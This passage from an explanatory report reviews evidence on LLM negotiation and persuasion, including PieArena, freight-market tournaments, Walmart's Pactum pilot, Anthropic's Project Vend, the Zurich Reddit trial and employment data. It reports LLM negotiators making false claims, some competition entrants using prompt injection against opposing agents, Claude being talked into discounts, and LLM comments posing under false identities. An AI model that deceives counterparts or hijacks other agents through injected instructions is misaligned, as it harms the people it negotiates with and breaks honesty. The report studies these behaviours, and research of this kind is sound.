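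| Deal | Recruiter's gain | Candidate's gain | Total | Recruiter's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, two days at home | 3 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| June, four days at home | 7 | 7 | 14 | 50% |
| June, two days at home | 9 | 1 | 10 | 90% |
| July, four days at home | 1 | 9 | 10 | 10% |

Splitting the difference on both issues gives each party 3 points, the smallest total. If each party instead gives way on the issue it cares less about, both gain 7. That total of 14 is the most any deal can produce, so the compromise captures 43 percent of the possible joint value. The recruiter would gain even more from a June start and two days at home, although that deal lowers the total to 10. A negotiator working for one side has to find trades that increase the total without giving most of the gain to the other side.

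### Bargaining programs before LLMs

Computers were already bargaining when Frey and Osborne rated negotiation as a bottleneck. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) describes an annual competition for negotiating programs that began in 2010. The programs exchange structured offers, and each has a private scoring table much like the one above. The competition may not have been very demanding, since a simple program that did not try to model its opponent later outperformed the strongest entrants from four of the contests. These programs could not discuss a deal in ordinary language.

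In 2017, a system called Deal or No Deal began to fill that gap. It was a neural network trained to bargain in written dialogue over several issues, with neither side able to see the other's rewards. It improved by practising against itself and by simulating how a conversation might continue before it replied. Nobody had given it written rules for good bargaining, although the 2003 task model had treated such rules as a condition for automating a task.

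Meta's CICERO followed in 2022. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes language models' strategic performance in that game as human-level. Neither system showed when a machine would out-bargain a trained negotiator in a business deal, but anyone building an automation index after 2017 had good reason to test negotiation instead of assuming it was safe.

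### GPT-5 against business school students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison with people, using scenarios adapted from MBA negotiation courses. It includes more than 25,000 negotiations between LLMs, plus 167 sessions with business school students, most of whom had just finished such a course. In 23 sessions the students negotiated with each other, and in the other 144 they negotiated with GPT-5 by text, with up to six rounds of messages. Earlier research found that trained students do about as well as professional negotiators, so they are a more demanding baseline than the general public.

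The 13 LLMs in the study were unusually good negotiators, because most candidates failed the screening tests. Of 326 chat models, 232 responded reliably, and 149 of those walked away all six times from a land sale in which no deal could satisfy both sides. Only 20 of the 149 completed six job negotiations without breaking a rule, disagreeing about the final terms or leaving someone worse off than with no deal. The researchers reached the final 13 by removing near-duplicates and models that were impractical to run, and adding some new releases.

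To measure how well negotiators create value, Zhu and colleagues had two students, or two copies of the same LLM, negotiate a job offer with several issues. The scores below are the average total gain from completed deals, as a fraction of the maximum possible. The number of deals each LLM completed in 20 attempts is in brackets. Before each message, LLMs with scaffolding (extra software around the model) wrote private notes on the offers so far and what the other side seemed to want, then planned their next move.

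| Negotiators | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Student pairs | 0.874 | not applicable |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 (19) | 0.970 (19) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 (20) | 0.948 (18) |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 (19) | 0.962 (15) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 (19) | 0.903 (20) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 (20) | 0.860 (12) |

Without scaffolding, three of the 13 models did significantly better than the students and six did significantly worse. With scaffolding, five did better and none did significantly worse.

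These averages leave out failed negotiations, which makes scaffolding look more helpful than it was for some models. If a failure counts as zero, Grok 3's score falls from 0.81 without scaffolding to 0.72 with it, because it completed four fewer deals. Claude Opus 4.5 improved either way, from 0.76 to 0.90.

A score for two copies of one model doesn't show how well that model does for itself against someone else. Zhu and colleagues therefore had different models negotiate with each other and estimated a skill rating θ for each from the shares they obtained:

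expected share of side 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_1 − θ_2 + first-speaker effect + role effect))).

Among models without scaffolding, GPT-5 had the highest rating (0.22) and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 had the lowest (−0.36). If neither speaking order nor role mattered, GPT-5 would get about 64 percent of the gain in a deal with ERNIE 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first in negotiations with several issues but eleventh when the only issue was price. A single rating for negotiation, like O*NET's, would hide that difference.

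In the price task with students, GPT-5 was always the buyer of a small property and a student was always the seller. Any deal divided a gain of $200,000 between them. Of 89 sessions, 82 ended in a deal. The main analysis used 68 of those deals, chosen to balance who spoke first and whether GPT-5 had scaffolding. GPT-5 got 60.3 percent of the gain. Its lead was significant even without scaffolding, when it got 58 percent.

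Some of this lead could come from being the buyer, because the roles never changed. In a similar price task between LLMs, the role effect was 0.47, enough to give one side about 62 percent of the gain against an equally skilled opponent. The property sale had different terms and may not have favoured the buyer at all, but swapping the roles would have shown whether it did.

The job task did assign roles at random. It had 55 sessions, 51 of which ended in a deal, and the analysis used 40 of those. The students got 53.8 percent of the gain and GPT-5, with scaffolding, got 46.2 percent. This difference could easily be due to chance. The students had received extra teaching on trading between issues just before this task. Zhu and colleagues conclude only that there is no evidence of a medium or large difference in either direction.

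The price task is fairly close to O*NET's middle example of negotiation, the wholesaler's contract. O*NET's high-level example, the ambassador's treaty, is much further from anything in *PieArena*. Every negotiation there had two parties and a fixed points table, while an ambassador often has to work out what a government wants as the talks proceed.

### Lying

Zhu and colleagues also had an LLM judge compare each message with the facts in the negotiators' instructions and count false claims. They checked the judge against other LLMs and human annotators, but acknowledge that some bias may remain. Without scaffolding, in negotiations between LLMs, the judge found these rates:

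| Model | False claims per 100 messages |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 23 |
| Grok 3 | 16 |
| Grok 4 | 11 |

Many models lied more when price was the only issue. The rate of lying for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 6 per 100 messages in negotiations over several issues to 47 per 100 in price haggling. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling depends on claims about costs, urgency or rival offers, which the other side cannot check.

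In deals with several issues, a negotiator that told one more lie per message than its opponent got about 3 percentage points more of the gain. This is a correlation, so the lies may not have caused the difference, and Grok 4 performed respectably while telling few lies.

Developers have since superseded all 13 models, so neither the bargaining scores nor the lying rates describe the best systems of late 2026.

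### Agents that gave too much away

Other studies found LLMs to be poor bargainers. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, used the house sale described above, with a seller's minimum of $225,000 and a buyer's maximum of $235,000. They compared existing data from human negotiators with 100 negotiations between two copies of each of four small OpenAI models. The humans typically settled at $230,000, midway between the limits. Two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the seller no gain, and the other two at $226,300 and $228,500. As sellers, three of the models often revealed their minimum, although they had been instructed not to.

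Since the buyer was a copy of the same model, a price of $225,000 shows that the model is bad at selling rather than buying. A more informative result is that the models hardly responded to bargaining power. When the instructions gave the buyer a strong alternative, GPT-4.1 nano's typical price was $235,000, the best possible result for the seller.

*PieArena* contradicts Shah and colleagues' conclusion that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. In *PieArena*, two copies of o4-mini, which both teams tested, captured 0.78 of the possible joint value, compared with 0.96 for GPT-5. Shah and colleagues tested four small models from one company, which is weak evidence for such a general claim.

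Small models are not the whole explanation, though. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied a much larger one, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. They had two copies negotiate a car purchase with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some conditions, the prompt told one or both sides which terms mattered most to the other. Results run from 0, the walk-away value, to 1, the best deal that side could hope for:

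| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When the seller had information about the buyer, the buyer's result rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044, even though the information should have helped the seller. The model's written reasoning showed that informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, often early in the negotiation, so the seller had not misunderstood the buyer.

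To find out what went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues checked whether each change in an agent's offer gave the other side something it wanted and whether it improved the terms that mattered most to the agent. A good trade does both, but when the agents made concessions, their own position on average stayed about the same or got worse. In the job example, a recruiter making this mistake would learn that the candidate wants to work from home, offer four days, and forget to ask for a June start. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

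The researchers then required each agent to name a concession and a demand before every offer. This did not make the deals more efficient, and when both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent.

Cosentino and colleagues set each side's walk-away value at the worst contract the rules allowed, so practically any deal was better than none. This may have encouraged generosity, since a seller with a good rival offer would have had more reason to hold out. But it does not explain why the agents failed to ask for things the other side could have given up with little loss.

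### Language models against specialised programs

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested LLMs against other negotiating programs in a simulated freight market, where shippers and carriers bargain over price. They built nine types of program. Some followed fixed rules, some searched through possible future moves, and others calculated the most profitable offer or learned from examples or practice. The researchers then put nine LLMs, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, into small markets with three of these programs as rivals.

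The two strongest rivals were a program that calculated the expected value of each possible offer and one that had learned to imitate a stronger negotiator. The LLMs did significantly worse than these two in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. Against the weakest rival, which followed fixed rules, they did significantly worse in ten comparisons and significantly better in four. Two of those four better results came from models that rarely completed a deal and so avoided the losses that the rule-based program made.

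Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was a partial exception. As a shipper, it averaged a profit of $1,264, compared with $1,118 to $1,163 for the three programs, but the difference was not significant. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with the same number of parameters completed only 2.5 percent of its deals, because on the researchers' single graphics card it usually took longer than the 90 seconds allowed. That result reflects the hardware more than the model's bargaining ability.

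The tournament included no people and none of the leading companies' best models, so it doesn't contradict GPT-5's results against students. It shows that an LLM can be the wrong tool for a narrow bargaining task. The negotiators could only make, accept or reject a numerical offer, so skill with words couldn't help them. For a forecast of automation, it matters little whether an LLM or a much simpler program takes over such work.

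### Why the results conflict

Differences in model strength explain much of the disagreement. Most of the clear failures came from small or older models, while *PieArena* had screened out most weak models. The gap was very large on some basic skills. GPT-5 correctly calculated what a deal was worth to itself in 99.6 percent of cases, while GPT-4.1, released a few months earlier, did so in 5.4 percent. A model that miscalculates a deal's value will struggle to recognise a good trade. However, differences in accuracy did not predict which model got the larger share once Zhu and colleagues accounted for which models were negotiating.

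Results also depend on the type of task. GPT-5 beat students at haggling in conversation, which rewards a firm opening and a willingness to hold out. The students did about as well as GPT-5 on deals with several issues, which also require the negotiator to keep track of many values and combine concessions. High scores for completed deals can also be misleading. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply-chain bargaining, argues that an agent should be judged by whether it serves the economic interests of the firm it represents, which it can damage by delaying an agreement or accepting a loss.

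Scaffolding helps reconcile *PieArena* with the car-purchase study. When Zhu and colleagues gave 12 models only the notes on what the other side wanted, three created significantly more value, compared with six when they added the planning step. This fits the finding that knowing the other side's priorities is not enough. The planning step may have worked better than the concession-and-demand template because it drew on the notes, which also recorded earlier offers, and revised the plan each round, while the template only structured the next offer. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two studies used different models and tasks.

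Results from the strongest model with the best scaffolding are the most relevant evidence for forecasting what machines can do, because one success shows that the ability exists. Failures matter more to a company choosing a cheap agent to buy its supplies.

### Warm and dominant agents

An LLM's instructions also affect its negotiation results. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a competition from MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent used the same model, GPT-4o mini, so differences in performance came from the instructions. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a job offer, a tenancy and the sale of a chair.

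The researchers had another LLM rate how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents reached more deals, and in the tenancy and job negotiations they earned more points overall. But they got less than colder agents from the deals they did reach, while dominant agents got more.

The two effects can pull in opposite directions because

expected gain = chance of a deal × average gain from a deal.

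Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal in 90 percent of negotiations and gains 50 points per deal, while a dominant agent reaches a deal in 70 percent and gains 60 points per deal. If failed negotiations score zero, the warm agent averages 45 points per negotiation and the dominant agent averages 42. Researchers who compared only completed deals would wrongly rank the dominant agent higher.

The entrants chose their own instructions, so the warm instructions may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they prepared the agent. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose setting warmth and dominance directly and varying them in small steps, which would separate their effects from those of the other instructions.

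Some successful tactics had no human equivalent. Certain entrants used prompt injection, putting text in a message that the opposing LLM may treat as an instruction. This can win a tournament between LLMs, but it would not work on a human buyer. The winning agent combined conventional negotiation preparation with methods specific to AI, so its victory is not straightforward evidence of how it would do against people.

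### Advisers, coaches and delegates

A capable agent does not automatically help the person using it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colours differently, and on each turn one player could propose a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones. Everyone played three games, each with a different form of optional help from the same LLM:

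- An adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move that the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself.

The LLM was Gemini 2.5 Flash with scaffolding, and groups made up entirely of these agents had outperformed human groups. Of the participants, 44 percent preferred the adviser and only 19 percent the delegate, but access to the delegate was the only form of help that significantly increased the group's total gain.

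The researchers attribute the difference to how players used the LLM's proposals, which created more joint value than the players' own under all three arrangements. Players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored the proposals, while the delegate submitted them unaltered. The delegate's proposals also helped the other players, and those without a delegate gained 21.6 percent more.

The evidence that people gained individually by delegating was only suggestive. The game also allowed very little communication, so it tested the choice of offers much more than persuasion. Still, the results are a reason for caution about exposure indices that measure how much time an LLM saves a worker. A negotiator who keeps control may get little benefit from a tool that would do better alone, and studies of people using the tool would then understate what it can do.

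### An LLM as mediator

O*NET's definition of negotiation emphasises reconciling differences between other people, which none of the experiments above tested. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, came much closer. They paired 344 people to negotiate the sale of a web domain by text. In half of the experiment, after a pair reached a deal, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person confidentially and proposed a revised agreement. The revision took effect only if both accepted it.

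The order matters because negotiators have reason to hide information until they agree on a price. A buyer with an urgent product launch would not want the seller to know about the deadline. Once the two sides have a deal to fall back on, the buyer can reveal the deadline without risking a higher price, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

Participants adopted the revised agreement 87 percent of the time. It added terms that people had almost never included themselves, and it rarely changed the price. Those who had the LLM's help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale. Earlier software for improving completed deals had much less success. In one study, only 21 of 163 pairs with inefficient deals improved them, partly because they had to reopen the negotiation themselves.

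GPT-4.1 was one of the weaker bargainers in *PieArena*, where two copies bargaining with each other without scaffolding captured 80.5% of the possible joint value. Mediation may have suited it better because a mediator has no position to defend, and both people could reject a bad proposal. An AI mediator is close to the tool that Eloundou and colleagues imagined in 2023 when they classed negotiating a purchase as exposed only with additional software.

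Acceptance does not prove that both people were better off, since some may simply have trusted the proposal. The experiment also had no human mediator for comparison. Much of the work of mediators, whom Frey and Osborne had rated safe, begins with two parties who cannot reach a deal, and the experiment did not start with such parties.

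## Evidence from deployed systems and the labour market

People and firms already use LLMs for selling, bargaining and customer service, and fraudsters use AI to deceive victims. Evidence from these uses is more realistic than the experiments, but it rarely includes a fair comparison with people. Usage records show what people request but not how well the LLM performs, companies choose which trials to publicise, and employment depends on many things besides AI capabilities.

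### Skills in half a million conversations

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, used a model to label 500,000 Claude conversations from one week of January 2025 by which of O\*NET's 35 skills Claude had exhibited. For each conversation, they gave the model the full list in random order, and it picked every skill that applied. Writing, Programming, Critical Thinking and Reading Comprehension were among the most common. The researchers describe the presence of Negotiation as minimal, along with that of physical skills such as Installation and Equipment Maintenance.

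Handa and colleagues interpret this pattern as showing where people complement current AI. That may be right for installing equipment, which a chatbot cannot do. It is much less convincing for negotiation, because a user's conversation with Claude usually includes no other party to negotiate with. Someone who asks for help with a letter to a landlord will do the bargaining elsewhere. The tagger would have only the letter and perhaps some advice to classify.

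The sample also excluded business customers and anyone using Claude through an API, which lets companies build a model into their own software. A firm that used Claude to bargain with its suppliers would probably use the API, so the data omit the setting where an LLM is most likely to negotiate.

High counts are just as hard to interpret. Active Listening was the second most common skill, which Handa and colleagues attribute to Claude's tendency to rephrase requests and ask clarifying questions. The same skill came last in Jadhav and Danve's benchmark, which rewarded long answers, so neither result is strong evidence of how well an LLM listens. The tags also don't distinguish expert performance from a poor attempt. Handa and colleagues checked 150 of their task labels by hand and found 86 percent acceptable at the most detailed level, but they report no similar check for the skill tags.

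### Where sales jobs rank by use

Later indices combine usage records with judgements about what LLMs could do. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure called observed exposure. It counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 labels rate it as feasible for an LLM and Claude's records show enough people using it for that task at work. Automated use gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. The score for an occupation is then

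observed exposure = Σ (share of working time × weight of task).

Suppose a sales representative spends 40 percent of the week on quotes that Claude produces automatically, 20 percent on pitches that Claude helps draft, and 40 percent visiting customers. The score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0, or 50 percent.

Computer programmers scored highest, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives at 70 percent. Sales representatives for wholesalers and manufacturers came sixth, at about 63 percent. In the version of the data that Jadhav and Danve analysed, the median occupation scored zero and only 67 of 756 scored above 30 percent.

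Customer service ranks high partly because of growing API traffic, which suggests that companies are building Claude into their support systems. This is better evidence of commercial usefulness than a rater's guess, but it doesn't show whether customers got what they wanted.

Because the measure relies on the 2023 labels, it also gives no credit to a task that a rater judged to need too much human interaction for an LLM, however often people use Claude for it. About 3 percent of recorded use is for tasks labelled not feasible. Anthropic presents the other 97 percent as agreement between theory and practice, and for most work it is. But if LLMs proved unexpectedly good at some interpersonal task, the evidence would be in the 3 percent that the measure excludes.

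Microsoft's index has no such filter. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They scored each occupation by adding up the following product over its work activities:

covered × completion rate × scope × importance.

Coverage is 1 if an activity makes up at least 0.05 percent of use, and 0 otherwise. The completion rate is how often Copilot appeared to finish the user's task. Scope is the share of conversations in which Copilot showed it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity.

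Tomlinson and colleagues single out sales, computing and administrative support as occupational groups with high scores. When the index appeared in July 2025, PPC Land, a marketing trade site, reported that customer service and sales representatives were among the highest-scoring individual occupations. The high scores for sales came mostly from information work, such as explaining products and answering questions.

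Tomlinson and colleagues separate what the user wants to achieve from what the AI does. This distinction matters for persuasion because a user who asks how to get a better price on a car is trying to negotiate, while the AI is giving advice. In 40 percent of conversations, the activities involved in the user's goal and those the AI performed did not overlap at all. Users or another model judged whether Copilot succeeded, so a sales pitch could count as a success because the salesperson liked it, even if no customer accepted it.

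Neither company's users are representative of the workforce. Of the about 9,700 regular Claude users surveyed for Anthropic's June report (2026), roughly 30 percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of US workers. The report also found that 7 percent of work conversations produced email drafts, and that 80 percent of conversations that produced marketing content were for work. Much of this text is presumably meant to persuade somebody, but the report classifies only the text itself, and nobody recorded how the recipients responded.

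### Walmart's suppliers

In 2021, Walmart's Canadian business tested a negotiation chatbot from Pactum on suppliers of goods for its own use, such as shopping carts. Remko Van Hoek and colleagues reported the results in *Harvard Business Review* in 2022. The chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of 89 suppliers, against a target of 20 percent, and a negotiation took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5 percent on the spending it negotiated and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days.

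The pilot had no matched group of suppliers negotiating with human buyers, so it cannot show that the chatbot bargained better than they would have. Walmart chose suppliers that its buyers were usually too busy to negotiate with individually. The realistic alternative for those contracts was a standard agreement, so a modest saving was worth having. Walmart's size also gave the chatbot bargaining power unrelated to the chatbot's skill.

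The pilot took place before ChatGPT existed, and the chatbot worked within limits that Walmart's buyers had set, so it is poor evidence about LLMs. It does show that a company could already automate bargaining over a few standard terms with willing suppliers, which is close to O\*NET's middle example of contracting with a wholesaler. That is good evidence against treating negotiation as a single task that only humans can do.

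Companies can also use an LLM for the conversation while keeping it away from the price. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, designed such a system for freight brokers, who hire trucking companies to carry loads. Two of the three work for a logistics company. A formula sets every offer:

offer = floor + (t / T)^(1/β) × (target − floor),

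where *t* is the current round, *T* is the last round, and β is 3 divided by the percentage gap between the floor and the target. Suppose the floor is $1,800. If the target is 10 percent higher, β is 0.3, and halfway through the talks the broker has moved only 10 percent of the way to the target, to about $1,818. If the target is just 1 percent higher, β is 3 and the broker has already moved 79 percent of the way. The broker therefore holds out when there is money to gain and settles quickly when there is not. A further rule stops the broker from withdrawing an earlier offer if the target changes during the talks.

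In simulations, this system saved about as much as an LLM with 20 billion parameters that chose its own prices. Nguyen and colleagues ran 115,125 negotiations, all over invented loads and without human truckers, so the results don't show how this design for deployment would perform in the market. They chose a formula because it costs almost nothing to run, a manager can audit it, and a trucker cannot use persuasion to change its price.

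### Claude as shopkeeper and trader

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop without that protection in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. According to Anthropic's account, *Project Vend*, staff talked Claude into giving out numerous discount codes and some free goods. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800.

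The customers worked for an AI company, and some enjoyed testing how far they could push the shopkeeper. Ordinary shoppers might have tried less hard, though people trying to cheat a real business would have more reason to persist. Anthropic did not have a person run a second shop under the same conditions for comparison. In a later phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money, but staff could still persuade Claude to agree to proposals that a sensible manager would have rejected at once.

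These failures concern the ability to resist persuasion, not the ability to persuade. The same model might win an argument about the minimum wage and then give a discount to anyone who asks. The shop's results also resemble those of the bargaining experiments in which LLMs conceded too much. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle its money needs to know about both abilities, but O\*NET's ratings for persuasion and negotiation do not separate them.

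In another experiment, *Project Deal*, Claude bought and sold personal belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted, and Claude agents then bargained with each other without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000. When Anthropic gave some employees a stronger model, they tended to get better prices, and those with the weaker model generally did not notice.

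This is evidence that LLMs can complete real trades and that the choice of model affects the terms. Because every buyer and seller used Claude, it is not evidence that Claude would trade better than a person. The participants were also colleagues trading small items, so they had little reason to deceive each other.

### The University of Zurich's Reddit trial

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran the most realistic, and most improper, test of written persuasion. They secretly posted more than 1,700 LLM-written comments on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. In some comments the LLM posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators disclosed the trial in April 2025.

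The people who replied had not consented to the test and thought they were talking with other members. The forum required users to disclose AI-generated comments. The researchers had used another LLM to infer some users' age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories. They argued that disclosure would have made the test unrealistic, and said they had reviewed the comments before posting them. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

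Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft summary, the researchers reported these rates:

| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| LLM with inferred personal details | 18% |
| LLM without personal details | 17% |
| LLM trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary members | 3% |

The sixfold lead over ordinary members rests on a weak comparison, because the researchers did not assign posts at random to an LLM or to a person making an equal effort. Many members leave a quick remark without seriously trying to win a delta, and some arrive after the discussion has moved on. The LLM also used false identities, so the result measures persuasion that includes deception. A claim to have survived abuse may persuade readers where the argument alone would not.

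Personal details made almost no difference, which fits the results of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The trial suggests that LLM comments can persuade people who have not agreed to talk to a machine. It is much weaker evidence about people who do not want to reconsider their views, because everyone who posts on this forum has asked for counterarguments. Nobody else can check the rates because the study and its data have not been published.

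### Fraud

Fraud is one use of persuasion whose cost can be measured. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 22,000 complaints that involved AI, with reported losses of about $893 million. That was roughly 4 percent of the nearly $21 billion in losses from all internet crime reported to the center.

The true share could be much higher or lower. Many victims never report a fraud, and someone who loses money to a well-written message may not know that an LLM wrote it. Other victims may wrongly suspect AI. The total also combines chatbots with cloned voices and faked video, so it doesn't measure how persuasive LLMs are.

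In the best-known case of deepfake fraud, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in early 2024 after a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The fraud depended on the authority of a familiar face, and nothing suggests that the criminals needed an unusually good argument. An O\*NET rating for persuasion would not have helped anyone foresee it, because impersonating a senior colleague is not part of anyone's job.

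Fraudsters may also profit from a system that is less persuasive than they are, because a success rate of one in ten thousand can be profitable if each message costs almost nothing to send. Higher losses could therefore come from cheaper attempts, better persuasion or both, and the FBI's figures do not distinguish between these causes.

### Jobs since ChatGPT

The most detailed recent employment evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records for 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, using GPT-4's labels from the 2023 index. Overall employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

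The picture was different for workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The resulting gap is

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19.

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. It arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them left, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

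The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research gives customer service as one of two examples of this pattern. It reports that employment of the youngest customer service representatives fell, while that of older ones stayed fairly stable or grew. One explanation is that LLMs can supply what a new recruit learns from a manual but not what an experienced colleague knows about handling an angry caller. Another is that firms find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people, in which case employment would fall first among the young, whatever LLMs could do.

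Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already diverging in some respects before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that jobs require, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. However, it persists when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

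The sample has particular weaknesses for studying sales work. It covers only full-time workers, underrepresents retail, and includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so it leaves out part-time shop assistants and anyone whose employer had closed.

National survey data show even less change. Anthropic compared workers in the quarter of occupations with the highest observed exposure, which include customer service, with workers in occupations that had none. The gap in unemployment between the two groups had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. Young people started jobs in the exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, but this drop was barely statistically significant. Those who were not hired might have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or returned to education.

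Telemarketing has changed far more. Broady and colleagues reported that employment in the occupation fell 51 percent between 2019 and 2024. Part of that period came before LLMs could hold a useful sales conversation, and call-blocking software and the move to online advertising may also have contributed.

Even a large improvement in capability may leave little trace in employment for years. The number of workers a firm needs is

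workers = work demanded / work done per worker.

If an LLM lets each customer service representative handle 25 percent more enquiries, and quicker service brings in 25 percent more enquiries, the firm needs as many representatives as before. If enquiries stay the same, it needs 20 percent fewer, but it may reduce their number gradually over several years as people leave. Meanwhile, a recession or a change in interest rates can change employment within months. Anthropic estimates that its method could detect a rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point among exposed workers relative to other workers, so it would miss smaller effects.

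Employment data also cover whole occupations, while persuasion is only part of a sales or service worker's job. An LLM that summarises calls and looks up orders could reduce hiring in customer service without persuading any customers.

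## Why human skill ratings misjudged machine ability

Frey and Osborne gave reasons for thinking that machines would be bad at persuading, so we can check which of those reasons were wrong. They appear in a short passage of the 2013 study about negotiation, persuasion and care. The argument is roughly this:

1. Negotiating, persuading and caring require social intelligence. A machine would have to recognise natural human emotion in real time and respond to it intelligently.
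2. A machine would also need the common sense that people use in social situations. People find this knowledge hard to put into words, and somebody would have to supply it to the machine.
3. Chatbots had failed to pass for human even in pure text, which is a simplified form of social interaction.
4. One way to supply the missing knowledge would be to scan and emulate a whole human brain, which was unlikely to work within a decade or two.
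5. Computers were therefore unlikely to take over social work in the next decade or two.

Chatbots had failed, so it was reasonable in 2013 to conclude that persuasion was safe from automation. But Frey and Osborne assumed that a machine would have to persuade people the way they thought humans do.

### Reading emotions

Most of the experiments in which LLMs changed people's minds used text. The LLMs could not see anyone's face or hear anyone's voice, but they still persuaded more people than canvassers and champion debaters did. The LLMs may have picked up some emotion from what people wrote, but they did not need the real-time recognition of emotion that Frey and Osborne had in mind.

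Frey and Osborne knew that engineers can avoid a perception problem by changing the task. Their example was Kiva Systems, whose warehouse robots navigated by reading bar-code stickers on the floor. Moving a conversation into text simplifies persuasion in a similar way. Frey and Osborne considered this too, but judged from the record of chatbots that it didn't help enough.

Recognising emotion probably matters more for care. A nurse has to notice that a patient is frightened before she can calm him, and a text experiment on the minimum wage provides little evidence about that skill.

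LLMs could also be good at persuasion but poor at other social tasks. For *SOCIALEVAL*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote 153 branching stories in which an LLM played the main character and chose what to say at each turning point. The best of 19 LLMs achieved the character's goal less often than the average graduate student, with a gap of 23.8 percentage points in Chinese and 17.2 in English. The LLMs tended to choose kind and cooperative replies even when these led to failure. When they only had to identify which reply showed a particular social ability, the gap was at most 5 points. These models are now old, and only 20 students took part. Still, the results suggest that "social intelligence" covers several abilities, and that a machine doesn't need all of them to persuade someone.

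### Common sense from data

The claim that somebody would have to supply common sense fits badly with the rest of the 2013 study. Frey and Osborne argued that, outside the bottlenecks, it was "largely already technologically possible to automate almost any task" given enough data. Machine translation was one of their examples. The United Nations publishes documents that experts have translated into six languages, so Google could measure how closely a program reproduced the experts' work without writing down what makes a translation good. Frey and Osborne also expected large databases of code to let algorithms learn to write programs.

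"The Future of Employment" (2013) argued that large datasets were making non-routine tasks automatable, but it did not apply this reasoning to conversation. A footnote in the study estimates that all the world's books contain about 480 terabytes of information and that a transcript of every word ever spoken would take up about 5 exabytes, roughly 10,000 times as much. No such transcript exists, but by 2013 people had spent years arguing, selling things and consoling each other in writing on the internet.

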